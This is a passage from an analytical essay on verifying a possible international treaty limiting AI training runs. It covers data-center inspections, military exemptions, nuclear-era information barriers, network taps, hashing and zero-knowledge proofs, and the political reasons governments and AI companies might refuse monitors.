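Inspectors could put a data center in more danger just by confirming that it does military work. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Confirming military work was harmless at a missile base, but at a data center it could help an enemy choose and justify a target.

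Inspectors could also learn where an attack would do lasting damage. Cloud companies divide a region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so customers who keep copies of their data in two zones can survive the loss of one. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Iranian strikes damaged several zones in Bahrain, and that Amazon said in September 2026 it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. Satellite images can show where the buildings are, but an inspector would need access to storage records to find out which ones hold the only copy of important data.

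Missile silos also had known locations, but their builders designed them to withstand attack. Most data centers have ordinary roofs, with cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers. These would be safer from drones, but outsiders could no longer estimate their capacity by counting cooling fans, so a monitor would have more reason to ask to go inside.

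### Keeping AI data centers away from military sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors could count chips or install cameras without passing weapons and command posts. They also want to keep AI chips apart from other computers. Power readings are easier to interpret if a building does only AI work, and in an emergency the operator could switch off the whole site without stopping, for example, a hospital's records system. They think states could do this within one or two years, assuming strong political support.

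Harack and colleagues give similar advice. They point out that a person learns very little from walking past a rack of AI chips but may learn a lot from walking past an advanced weapon. A government that puts both on the same site may have to refuse an otherwise harmless inspection or move its equipment in a hurry.

The United States has been opening military and nuclear sites to AI data centers. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for them, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, where other facilities do nuclear weapons work. In October the Air Force offered companies land on five bases, including Edwards in California, where it tests new aircraft. These sites have land, guards and in some cases good power connections, which are hard to find quickly elsewhere. But a foreign inspector who came to Edwards to count a company's chips might pass the country's newest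 bombers.

Separating data centers from military bases has drawbacks even for a government that wants inspections. It would give up convenient land and might have to pay for guards and power lines that a base already has. If it also built separate data centers for the military's own AI work, their size would show how much computing power the military had, and an enemy would know which buildings to attack. The military data centers would also need spare capacity for a crisis. An army that normally used 2,000 chips but wanted 20,000 in a war would have to leave 18,000 idle or find other work for them. In a shared data center, paying customers could use those chips until the army needed them.

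The proposal to move commercial data centers off military bases would keep inspectors away from aircraft and weapons, but it would not stop military jobs from running on commercial chips.

### What happens if military sites are exempt?

A government could instead ask to exempt its military data centers from inspection. Scher and Thiergart expect inspections of data centers that run classified networks to be politically difficult, so such a request is likely. The danger is that the government would use the exempt data centers for secret training runs.

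The size of a safe exemption follows from the treaty's threshold. If a run of 10²⁶ operations must not go undetected for a year, and each exempt chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% of its capacity, the limit is:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 365 × 86,400) ≈ 7,900 chips

That many H100 chips need about 11.5 megawatts. Amazon's planned expansion for the US government is more than a hundred times larger. Not all of it will be for classified work or AI chips, but even a tenth of it would be far too much to exempt. The limit would also shrink as chips became faster, unless the parties raised the threshold.

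Exempting only small sites would not help much if a government could connect them. Scher and Thiergart consider a run divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. One site would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, while all 20 together would take 29 days, or about 38 days if dividing the work required 30% more chip time. Each site would use about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. A limit on exemptions would therefore have to apply to the country's total number of exempt chips.

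Harack and colleagues suggest allowing a small number of exemptions at first and perhaps reducing it over time. They note that a rival could infer what share of a country's computing was military from the number and size of the exemptions alone. A small exemption might not cover the government's needs, while a large one would reveal the scale of its military computing and make the treaty easy to evade. Insiders might expose some cheating, but Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programs would not work well inside armed forces or secret government projects.

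Earlier treaties offer only limited guidance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets nuclear-armed members keep inspectors out of their weapons plants, but it also allows those members to have nuclear weapons. An agreement on training runs would instead restrict the same governments that wanted their military sites exempted, so a site closed to inspectors could undermine the whole agreement. Harack and colleagues also describe ways for a military to show compliance without revealing where its chips are. These might make exemptions unnecessary, but they depend on monitoring equipment that is not yet ready.

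### Military computing and the five questions

Outsiders can learn from contracts and procurement notices which companies supply the armed forces, though this is easier in the United States than in China. They usually can't tell how much military work runs in a shared data center or whether it has increased this week.

Inspectors checking a limit on training runs need to confirm that no combination of jobs exceeded the threshold. They can do this without knowing which jobs are military, but they may have to ask about military jobs that are too large to leave unexplained.

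The building mostly determines what else inspectors could see. In a shared data center, military jobs run alongside many other kinds of work. A separate section for military jobs hides the work but shows its scale. On a base, inspectors may see weapons that have nothing to do with computing.

Knowing when military work takes place matters most during a crisis and may be worthless a month later. Figures for spare capacity stay accurate until the company adds chips or customers, and a weak point in the power supply remains until someone rebuilds it. A stolen military model is as easy to copy as a commercial one. Newer models may soon surpass it, but if it can reproduce intelligence reports from its training data, those reports could endanger their sources for decades.

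The government's military secrets may be in a company's building, on chips the company also rents to others. When the American government negotiated the chemical weapons treaty, the secrets at stake belonged mostly to industry, but protecting military sites still caused the most trouble. At a shared data center, the government could not open the company's part of the building to inspectors without also considering the part it uses itself.

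## Can compliance be checked without exposing the rest?

A government could more easily let inspectors into a building it shares with a company if they learned only whether the state had kept the agreement. Weapons scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. Under a treaty that limits warheads, rather than the missiles that carry them, inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design.

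### How to check a warhead without seeing inside it

Plutonium gives off gamma rays, and each isotope (variety of the element) emits them at its own energies. A good detector can therefore tell weapon-grade plutonium from the kind in spent reactor fuel. But the full reading could also reveal the exact mix of isotopes and what surrounds the plutonium, which the host wants to keep secret. An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspector:

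1. The two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium.
2. The host brings the object in a closed container, and a detector measures it behind shielding.
3. The computer compares the reading with the agreed limits and turns on a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.
4. The computer erases the reading, so the inspector sees only the light.

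In August 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a device of this kind, which checked six properties of a real, secret plutonium weapon part. The United States, Russia and the IAEA had been working on similar equipment since 1996 but ended their project in 2002 without putting the equipment into use. Britain and Norway later developed an information barrier together. In a 2009 exercise Norway played the nuclear-armed state, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. No arms treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm warheads.

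The host fears that the device stores the reading or secretly transmits it, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green whatever it measures. Either side would feel safer if it built the device or had it to itself for a few days, but that would make the other side more suspicious. The host also can't let inspectors take the device home after a measurement, in case it still holds the reading.

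One answer is to build many identical devices and let the inspectors choose which to use and which to take apart. Suppose there are ten, and the host has rigged five. If the inspectors use one and take apart three more, the chance that they use a rigged device and find nothing wrong with the three is about 6%. This assumes they would recognize a rigged device when they took it apart, but a skilled agency could alter a chip in ways that are very hard to find, even with a microscope.

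In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. The host loads each detector with a secret starting count. If neutrons passing through a real warhead would add 300 counts at some point, the host starts that detector at 700, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,000. A dummy that added 450 would bring it to 1,150. The inspectors see about 1,000 at every point on a real warhead and learn nothing about its shape. They choose at random which detectors to use on the object being checked and which to use on a warhead they already accept as real, so the host can't load false counts to help a dummy pass. A 2016 laboratory experiment tested the idea on blocks of metal. Inspectors would still need one warhead that they were sure was real.

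### Why data may be easier to check

A radiation detector is complicated, and one side has to trust whoever built it. In a data center, the evidence is already digital, and a simple piece of glass can split the light in a fiber-optic cable into two identical signals, so each side can examine the same data on its own computer.

In a June 2026 working paper, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, built a monitoring system around this advantage. It works roughly like this:

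1. Glass splitters on the cables into and out of a cluster give the host's computer and the monitor's computer the same data. The splitters contain no electronics that could hide a function.
2. The monitor's computer calculates a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the original.
3. The host's computer calculates the hash too, and sends the monitor's version out of the building only if the two match. The host therefore knows that the message contains nothing else. It keeps the underlying data.
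4. Later, the monitor chooses some hashes at random. In a sealed room at the site, both sides' computers repeat the work behind those hashes and check that they get the recorded result. Only the verdict leaves the room.

If the monitor checks *n* random samples and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*n* of the recorded work breaks the rules. With 300 clean checks, that limit is about 1%, however large the data center is. But this covers only work that passed through the splitters, so the monitor also needs cameras and physical inspections to make sure no cables bypass them.

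A hash doesn't reveal the data, but someone who guesses the data correctly can confirm the guess by checking that it produces the same hash. The host can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it. Even then, the number and timing of the hashes would show when the cluster was busy.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the fingerprinting step, which is meant to provide evidence that declared jobs ran as described and that the known chips did no other work. The device still has to be developed. Cankaya's system is also better suited to serving a model than to training one, because answering a user is a short, separate job, while a training run ties thousands of chips together for months.

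### Proofs that reveal nothing

Another possible advantage of computing is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. An honest party nearly always succeeds, and a cheat rarely does. In principle, a company could prove that its training run stayed below a threshold without showing anyone the code or model weights.

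Zero-knowledge proofs take a great deal of computation for large AI models. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes the ideal check as one that is quick and reveals nothing, but there are known limits on achieving both. Cankaya would use zero-knowledge proofs only if they became practical, and for now relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

Even if a proof is perfect, the public claim it proves can also give away the secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) points out that if only one system could satisfy the claim, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct that system. For example, proving that a run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations reveals little, but proving its exact number of operations and the model's size reveals much of what a competitor wants to know.

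A proof about one run also cannot rule out a second run on chips the host has not disclosed. Inspectors at a missile base could see that a silo was empty, but a monitor of computing needs some physical evidence of what all the chips were doing. Most of the engineering work has gone into collecting that evidence safely.

### What each method collects and reveals

The table follows the data through the main technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe:

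| Method | What it collects | Who handles the raw data | What the monitor learns | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A record of the code, data and model in each job | The host's own chips | A signed certificate, or a pass or fail | The number, size and timing of jobs. If someone breaks the chip's protection, possibly everything. |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Devices that both sides have examined | Whether the traffic fits the declared jobs | Pieces of weights, code and users' data, if the devices are insecure |
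| Power meters and other analog sensors | Electricity use, temperature, electromagnetic readings | Secured chips that analyze the readings | Whether the declared jobs explain the activity | Busy hours and spare capacity. Detailed readings may also show the type of work. |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and saved weights from parts of a job | A small cluster that both sides guard | Whether the results match | Whatever the output can carry or the operators can remember |

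### Security features inside the chips

Many chips have a feature called secure boot, which is meant to let them start only with approved basic software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job it runs. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties give encrypted data to an agreed program that neither can change, and see only the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

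Chips can observe their own work directly, so this method could eventually give the most precise answers. But the protection has often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Companies can't repair some flaws once a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

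The United States and China would also each have to trust chips designed by the other's companies. A Chinese monitor might doubt a certificate from Nvidia chips, and an American monitor might doubt one from Huawei chips. Specialists could check sample chips by stripping them layer by layer and comparing them with the design, but the maker would have to disclose the design, which is another trade secret.

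### Network taps and power sensors

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing data centers. A tap between servers might intercept 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic or analyze it immediately. Taps between individual chips would intercept more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the building. Nobody can yet prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

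If the chips encrypt the data they send to each other, the host also has to choose between giving the tap's computer a key, which makes the tap more valuable to a spy, and turning the encryption off, which makes the whole network less secure.

A power meter collects much less information. But electricity use can't be converted simply into a number of operations, because useful work can take up anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of a chip's capacity, depending on the job and the software. Scher and Thiergart add that a mix of old and new chips makes the readings harder to interpret. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) begins to study these limits with a benchmark.

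More detailed readings would help both a monitor and a spy tell one job from another. A host could safely publish its monthly electricity use, which would show very little about the jobs. Readings taken many times a second might be enough to identify a particular training job, so the host would want a sealed computer to analyze them.

### The trusted cluster

Because re-running samples of training requires the weights, Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a small trusted cluster that each side protects from the other. The monitor supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The host controls the area around them and can block cables and radio signals, watch the operators, search them as they leave, and limit how much information goes out.

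Exchanging control in this way is easier than agreeing on a single device for both purposes, but the cluster may be too slow. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips, if the company saved the weights every hour, a trusted cluster with 1,000 similar chips would need 100 hours to repeat one hour of training. It could check about 21 of the 2,160 hours before the run ended. If all 21 were clean, the monitor could be 95% confident only that less than about 13% of the hourly records were false. Saving the weights every six minutes would allow about 210 shorter checks and lower the limit to 1.4%, but the company would have to store ten times as many copies of the weights, at least temporarily.

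Different types of chip also round numbers differently, so a correct result may not exactly match the monitor's rerun. The monitor could use the same type of chip as the host, but then it would have to trust chips that the host's suppliers might have made. Simulating those chips on other hardware could take about 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed.

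Someone also has to decide what to do about unusual results. A fixed program can be limited to reporting yes or no, but it may not handle an unexpected training method. Human experts can investigate, but they remember what they have seen. AI auditors could investigate and then have their memories erased. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable enough to do this. Agents can now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so their reliability is a bigger concern than their ability. Both governments would also have to trust whoever trained the auditor.

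### Filterability

Daley argues that a monitoring system should have "filterability", meaning that it separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the host check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore other secrets is not enough. The scanner at Votkinsk met this standard because the Soviets controlled which part of the missile it showed and the images stayed at the site.

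In Cankaya's system, the host can easily check what monitors pass on, because its own computer handles every outgoing message. Checking what they collect is harder. The host can see where the glass splitters are, but it knows less about the inner workings of a chip with monitoring features designed by a rival's company.

The host may find it hardest to check what data the monitors keep. It can't be sure that a computer has deleted a file, even if the computer reports that it has. The host would therefore have to keep the monitor's equipment in the building permanently, much as it would keep a detector that had been near a warhead, or destroy it afterwards. The monitor could accept this if the equipment was cheap and the monitor could examine identical copies beforehand.

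Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure has demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He adds that this does not show that a whole monitoring system could be filtered to keep other secrets from a hostile state. A real system would involve many tasks over several years, and the hostile state could combine the answers with information from satellites, spies and other sources.

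Leaked information is often measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If a rival is already 99% sure of the answer, hearing it reveals only about 0.08 bits on average. The same system can therefore leak different amounts to different rivals, and the host can't calculate the leak exactly without knowing what the rival already knows.

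### What a series of harmless answers can reveal

Limiting the output to yes or no protects the weights very well. A trillion-weight model takes up 16 trillion bits, so sending it at one answer, or one bit, a second would take about 500,000 years. A useful training method is much easier to leak. If an engineer could explain it in a 100-character sentence, a device rigged to leak it could send it in about 800 yes-or-no answers. Baker and colleagues also warn that outputs of a few kilobytes might leak algorithms or small amounts of users' data.

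Even if the device works as intended, its answers can reveal a lot. A monitor that asks every day whether a large run is under way learns when the run began and ended. It can learn more by varying the question. Suppose the monitor knows that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, and can ask whether the total exceeded a threshold, choosing a new threshold after each answer. Ten answers would be enough to find the size of the run to within about 1%.

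The two sides can prevent most of this by fixing the questions, the thresholds and the dates in advance. One monthly answer about all of a country's declared data centers would reveal much less than a daily answer about each one. But it would give less warning of a large run, and warning is the purpose of the treaty in Daley's reference case.

False alarms could reveal more than a monitoring system's one-bit answers. Suppose monitors check 50 data centers every month and wrongly report a problem 1% of the time. They would make 600 checks a year and raise about six false alarms, each of which the host would have to explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors first ask for clarification and then investigate more closely. They also suggest showing secret material first to the host's own employees who already have access to it. If doubts remained, the monitor might eventually ask to see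 the code. Before accepting a one-bit system, a host would need to know how often it would have to disclose this extra information.

### What stored data could reveal later

Once the host hands over reports, it can't take them back, and a rival might reexamine them years later with better AI. The host could limit what a rival could learn by keeping the data and giving the monitor only hashes or verdicts. Baker and colleagues suggest storing users' requests for as little as a few days, encrypted and in the owner's country. The monitor could also choose a random sample by its hashes, without seeing the contents, and ask the company to keep only that sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add roughly 0.01% to the cost of running a model.

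But better AI could also find old violations. Baker and colleagues mention that the parties could lock up copies of programs until checking methods improved, which might deter a state from cheating over a long period. Deleting everything after a week protects the host's users and research, but also removes evidence that might later have exposed a violation or cleared the host of suspicion. The two sides could keep code for longer than personal conversations, since a few short programs may be enough to explain a whole training run without revealing private information such as medical histories.

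### Can the host trust the monitoring equipment?

To guard against hidden functions in taps and sensors, Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, published designs, watch the factory, scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The host should also keep the devices off the internet, so that even if some had a hidden function, the monitor would struggle to collect their data or send thousands of them an order at once.

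These precautions resemble those for warhead detectors, but on a much larger scale. A treaty might need a few dozen radiation detectors, whereas monitoring computing precisely could need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions in all. One sensor per server rack would be easier to inspect and install, but less precise. Glass splitters help because they contain so little to check. The computers that receive the signals are still complicated, but the host can keep them in a sealed room and control the only channel through which they can send data out.

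A government would be most cautious about equipment near its military work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that government data centers could have no outside connection except to send short, checkable statements that they had complied. That would be better than exempting them, since the monitor would at least receive those statements. But it would cover only data centers with the devices that produce the statements, and a military may not want even a sealed computer from a rival in the building.

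### How much of this works now?

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, makes the optimistic case that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. In a longer 2025 study, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify an agreement regulating the computation in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs simple monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate data center, which both sides have checked, to analyze the evidence privately.

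Baker and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that companies could train large models across many small data centers, that algorithms might improve quickly, that armed forces would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. Their conclusion is therefore more convincing than one that assumes cooperative hosts and a few huge buildings, but it is still a forecast about equipment that engineers have not yet tested against a determined government. They found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but expected that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research had been done.

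The research has been small compared with the industry it would monitor. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of monitoring devices, and another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for such hardware more generally. Several new designs and studies appeared in 2026, but publishing a design is only an early step toward a device that both governments have tried to break. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described the available methods as varying in maturity and needing further testing. Chinese and Western scholars wrote the paper together, which is useful because each government is more likely to trust a method that its own experts have helped to test.

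Until the devices are ready, states could use simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up joint monitoring of the gates, to make sure no chips leave, in less than two years. Monitors could also interview employees or give them a confidential way to report violations. A training run would be hard to hide from everyone working on it. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, though AI may reduce the number a project needs.

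Interviews could expose company secrets, because an employee who knows enough to report a hidden training run probably also knows how the company trains its models. The two sides could agree on a short list of questions and have a host government official attend ordinary interviews, but an employee may not report a violation in front of that official. A private meeting would protect the employee better but give the host less control over what the monitor learned.

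## Would governments and companies have more reason to refuse than past hosts did?

Even if engineers finish the monitoring equipment, governments and companies would still have to agree to install it. No state has yet had to accept or refuse inspectors under an AI treaty, so people who disagree about whether states would accept them argue mostly from the history of older weapons.

### Baker's case for qualified optimism

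In 2023 Baker searched the history of nuclear arms control for objections as serious as those AI inspections would probably meet. Baker counts a problem as manageable if governments adopted a nuclear inspection system that faced one at least as hard, and the system worked.

Inspectors would have to know where the data centers are. Baker expects governments to tolerate this, since nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based their missiles. Inspectors would also have to examine the chips. If engineers find a secure way to do this without exposing data or code, most of the remaining objection disappears. Hosts may still dislike having foreigners close to their secrets, even when nobody can say what would go wrong. But past hosts accepted that risk when they let the IAEA put cameras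 near centrifuges and let rival officers stand beside covered warheads.

Baker's argument depends mostly on whether inspectors could check AI work without seeing most of the valuable research. Nuclear inspectors managed this with centrifuges, missiles and bombers, but Baker says it is unclear whether AI inspectors could. Nuclear inspectors also never had to check what a computer program was doing, so nuclear history can't settle the question. The argument is therefore more useful as a list of things to invent than as a forecast that states will agree. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, which an agreement would affect directly.

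The history is more reassuring about leaks. Baker cites a 1998 IAEA report in which the agency said it had handled a very large amount of confidential information since 1970 without a substantiated leak, and that no inspected government had complained of one. The agency was judging its own record, but those governments were free to contradict it.

Baker also recommends starting small. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors. During the 1960s it extended its inspections to all nuclear facilities a state declared, and in the 1990s it began to cover undeclared ones in many states. In the early years, governments would have rejected short-notice inspections as a breach of their sovereignty. A limited AI inspection system with flexible legal powers could grow in the same way, as companies found out how much harm inspectors did.

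The IAEA needed more than three decades to get that far, and took the last step only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. There may be less time with AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that chemical inspectors can still largely use their 1997 procedures, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley accepts that better technology can help inspectors see more while intruding less, but thinks the political problems feed one another:

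1. The host fears what a rival could infer from its data, so it restricts what it hands over.
2. With less data, the monitoring state is less sure that the host is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the monitoring state use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the host's fear of spying.

Better AI models could help analysts spot a hidden training run in sparse data, but could also help them extract more secrets from the same data. The host therefore has to judge each request by the most a rival might ever learn from it. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for an agreement.

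The third step has a precedent in the test ban debates. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Whether this would help a state cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging, and other signs that might reveal the test. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and called the treaty unverifiable. Supporters emphasized how hard cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same fight over how small a hidden training run monitors must be able to find, and how quickly. Some objections will expose real flaws, and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

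In a milder example from Baker, New START required the United States and Russia to share data from missile flight tests, although the chief American negotiator thought they no longer needed it to check compliance. Some senators wanted the data shared because it had been important under the previous treaty. Domestic pressure can therefore make a government disclose information that does little for verification.

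A good reply to Daley is that governments often settle for less than certainty. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest inspection agreements had undeclared nuclear activities, yet the inspection system kept operating. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted by Harack and colleagues), and the Senate still approved the INF Treaty. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise argues from nuclear experience that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking.

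Harack and colleagues also see more room for compromise than Daley does. Negotiators can adjust which chips the rules cover, how long after a training run the check happens, where the checking equipment is located, and how certain the result must be. A host that refuses immediate reports might accept delayed ones, though delayed reports would be of little use in a treaty meant to give warning.

A writer on the legal site Lawfare thinks governments could ease the fear of spying by using code instead of human inspectors to do the checking. This could weaken the first step of the loop if the host trusts the code and the machine that runs it, but a legislator could still ask for a second machine.

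The loop is likely to be strongest where a single violation could be decisive. Governments could tolerate unfinished IAEA evaluations partly because a bomb program usually takes years. If a government believes that one hidden training run could give its rival a permanent lead, it has much less reason to accept doubt.

Daley would try to slow the loop by having experts test the doubts before politicians argue about them. The experts would agree in advance on what a cheat could do, disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them, and publish the margin of error. A panel that both countries trusted would handle the secret parts. Daley doesn't expect this to break the loop, and the two countries would still have to agree on the panel.

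### Data centers and AI weapons

The difficulty also depends on what the agreement covers. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify that partners were using pooled resources for a shared goal, because joint institutions usually show members enough of their work. They expect rules on computation in data centers to become verifiable after five years of serious work. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on weapons that use AI as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

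Drones are harder to monitor than data centers, which stay in one place and have cables that monitors can attach equipment to. A drone's owner can change its software between an inspection and a battle. An army also has an obvious reason not to let a possible enemy study how its drones choose targets.

Harack and colleagues therefore prefer agreements about the sources of power. They say coal and steel, which European states put under joint control after the Second World War, were easier to govern than the tanks made from them. Rules on chips and training would similarly avoid having to open up every weapon that contains a trained model.

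Still, armed forces may train and run the software for those weapons in a data center. A government that would never let inspectors open a drone may also refuse to let them into the building where the drone's software is made. Harack and colleagues' distinction is sound for a purely commercial site but weaker for one the military also uses.

Armed forces might also ask for a way to stop inspections in an emergency. Baker notes that START let either country suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. The negotiators expected such suspensions to be rare, and nobody could build a large missile force during a short pause. A three-month pause at a data center would be long enough for the 90-day training run in the earlier example.

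### Do more dangerous weapons get closer inspection?

Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand strong verification of AI because they may consider it so valuable. By contrast, they write, the great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections, partly because those powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. But the owners of a valuable technology also have more to hide.

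At a two-day event in April 2026, Miars, Riley and colleagues tried to measure the relationship between danger and inspection, using treaty data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. *Trust but Quantify* scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features: the number of ways to check compliance, the depth of inspectors' access, whether inspectors are independent of the parties, whether inspections start automatically, the provisions on satellites and other national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The first two features have the most weight.

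| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty scored above the high-risk average, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about a third as much as New START. Miars and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. They think the American and Soviet treaties scored highest because both sides had equal ability and equal reason to demand inspections.

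The Iran deal fits this explanation badly. Iran accepted inspections even though the other parties did not open their own plants in return. It agreed largely to get relief from sanctions, which suggests that a big enough reward can make up for unequal terms.

The scores also have limits as evidence about refusal. They measure the rights written into an agreement, which states may never use, as with the chemical treaty's challenge inspections. Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves, although readers can change them in an online tool. Most seriously, the data cover only agreements that states reached. They omit the complete test ban that failed in 1963 and the biological inspection protocol that the United States rejected in 2001, the cases in which a host's refusal mattered most.

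For AI, Miars and colleagues expect governments to accept reports and agreed triggers for further checks more easily than deep access to models or training data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar design, with continuous monitoring of computing and visits mainly when something looks wrong. They base this on the centre's data on 99 ways of checking compliance, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

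They would also let unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically. Governments hesitate to accuse a state with a powerful protector, which is one reason challenge inspections have not happened, and an automatic trigger would remove that obstacle. But the host could no longer talk a rival out of a visit, so it would want to know the false alarm rate before signing.

### AI companies and chemical companies

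In the United States alone, inspectors could choose among thousands of chemical plants. A British plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals gets a visit of up to four days every three or four years, so inspectors are there about 0.3% of the time. By contrast, only a few companies train the largest AI models, and monitors would probably have equipment in their data centers all year.

A secret is also a larger part of an AI company's business than of a large chemical firm's, because the AI company may earn most of its money from one family of models, while the chemical firm sells hundreds of products. The costs of developing a drug and a model are not so far apart after allowing for inflation. The average new drug in the 1990s figures cost about $194 million to develop, and the computing alone in the example training run cost $420 million.

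Companies may also worry about where inspectors will work next. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000–3 million. An inspector able to understand a training run could therefore earn several times as much by joining a competitor. Higher pay and a multi-year ban on taking such jobs would help, though the ban would make recruitment even harder.

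A single AI company has more influence than a single chemical company had. The government could have lost one chemical firm's support and still had the rest of the industry's support for the treaty, but one AI company may own a large share of the chips to be monitored and also supply the armed forces. Having so few companies also makes negotiation easier, since the heads of the main AI developers could meet in a small room, while the chemical industry had to bring roughly 400 delegates to Canberra.

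Leading figures at AI developers have already asked for some of the necessary tools. On July 28, 2026, figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on technology for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Chemical companies similarly began by supporting the aim and then spent years on the procedures. The AI developers' request does not commit anyone to admitting a foreign inspector.

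What companies would gain depends on the agreement. American chemical firms had stopped making chemical weapons, so a ban improved their reputation without reducing their sales. An AI company, however, sells what monitors would be watching. Under Daley's reference case, it could keep training, but its government would get the main benefit, a warning of what a rival state is doing. A limit on training would restrict the company more but could also benefit it more. A developer that wants to slow down but fears that a Chinese company will overtake it has a reason to accept monitors if they also watch that company.

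Companies would insist on that symmetry. When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Baker reports that the nuclear-armed states eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. Equal treatment of competitors was enough to remove the complaint, and it is easier to arrange than perfect secrecy.

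AI companies have more reason to resist monitoring than chemical companies did, because monitors would stay on site longer and could endanger more of the business. AI companies' support for an agreement would probably depend on whether it restrained their rivals.

### The United States and China

The United States and China would have different things to hide. China would learn less from inspections about the number and size of American data centers than the United States would learn about Chinese ones, because American permits, contracts and company accounts are easier to find. By this measure, China has more reason to refuse. Inspectors in China might also find restricted American chips, or learn that Chinese companies had less computing power than their government would like others to believe.

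The country with the best technology has more to fear from being copied. Baker found that technical leaders worried most about industrial espionage in the nuclear negotiations. Japan, for example, wanted especially strict secrecy rules for IAEA inspectors. The strongest AI models are American, so the United States would have more training methods and model weights worth stealing.

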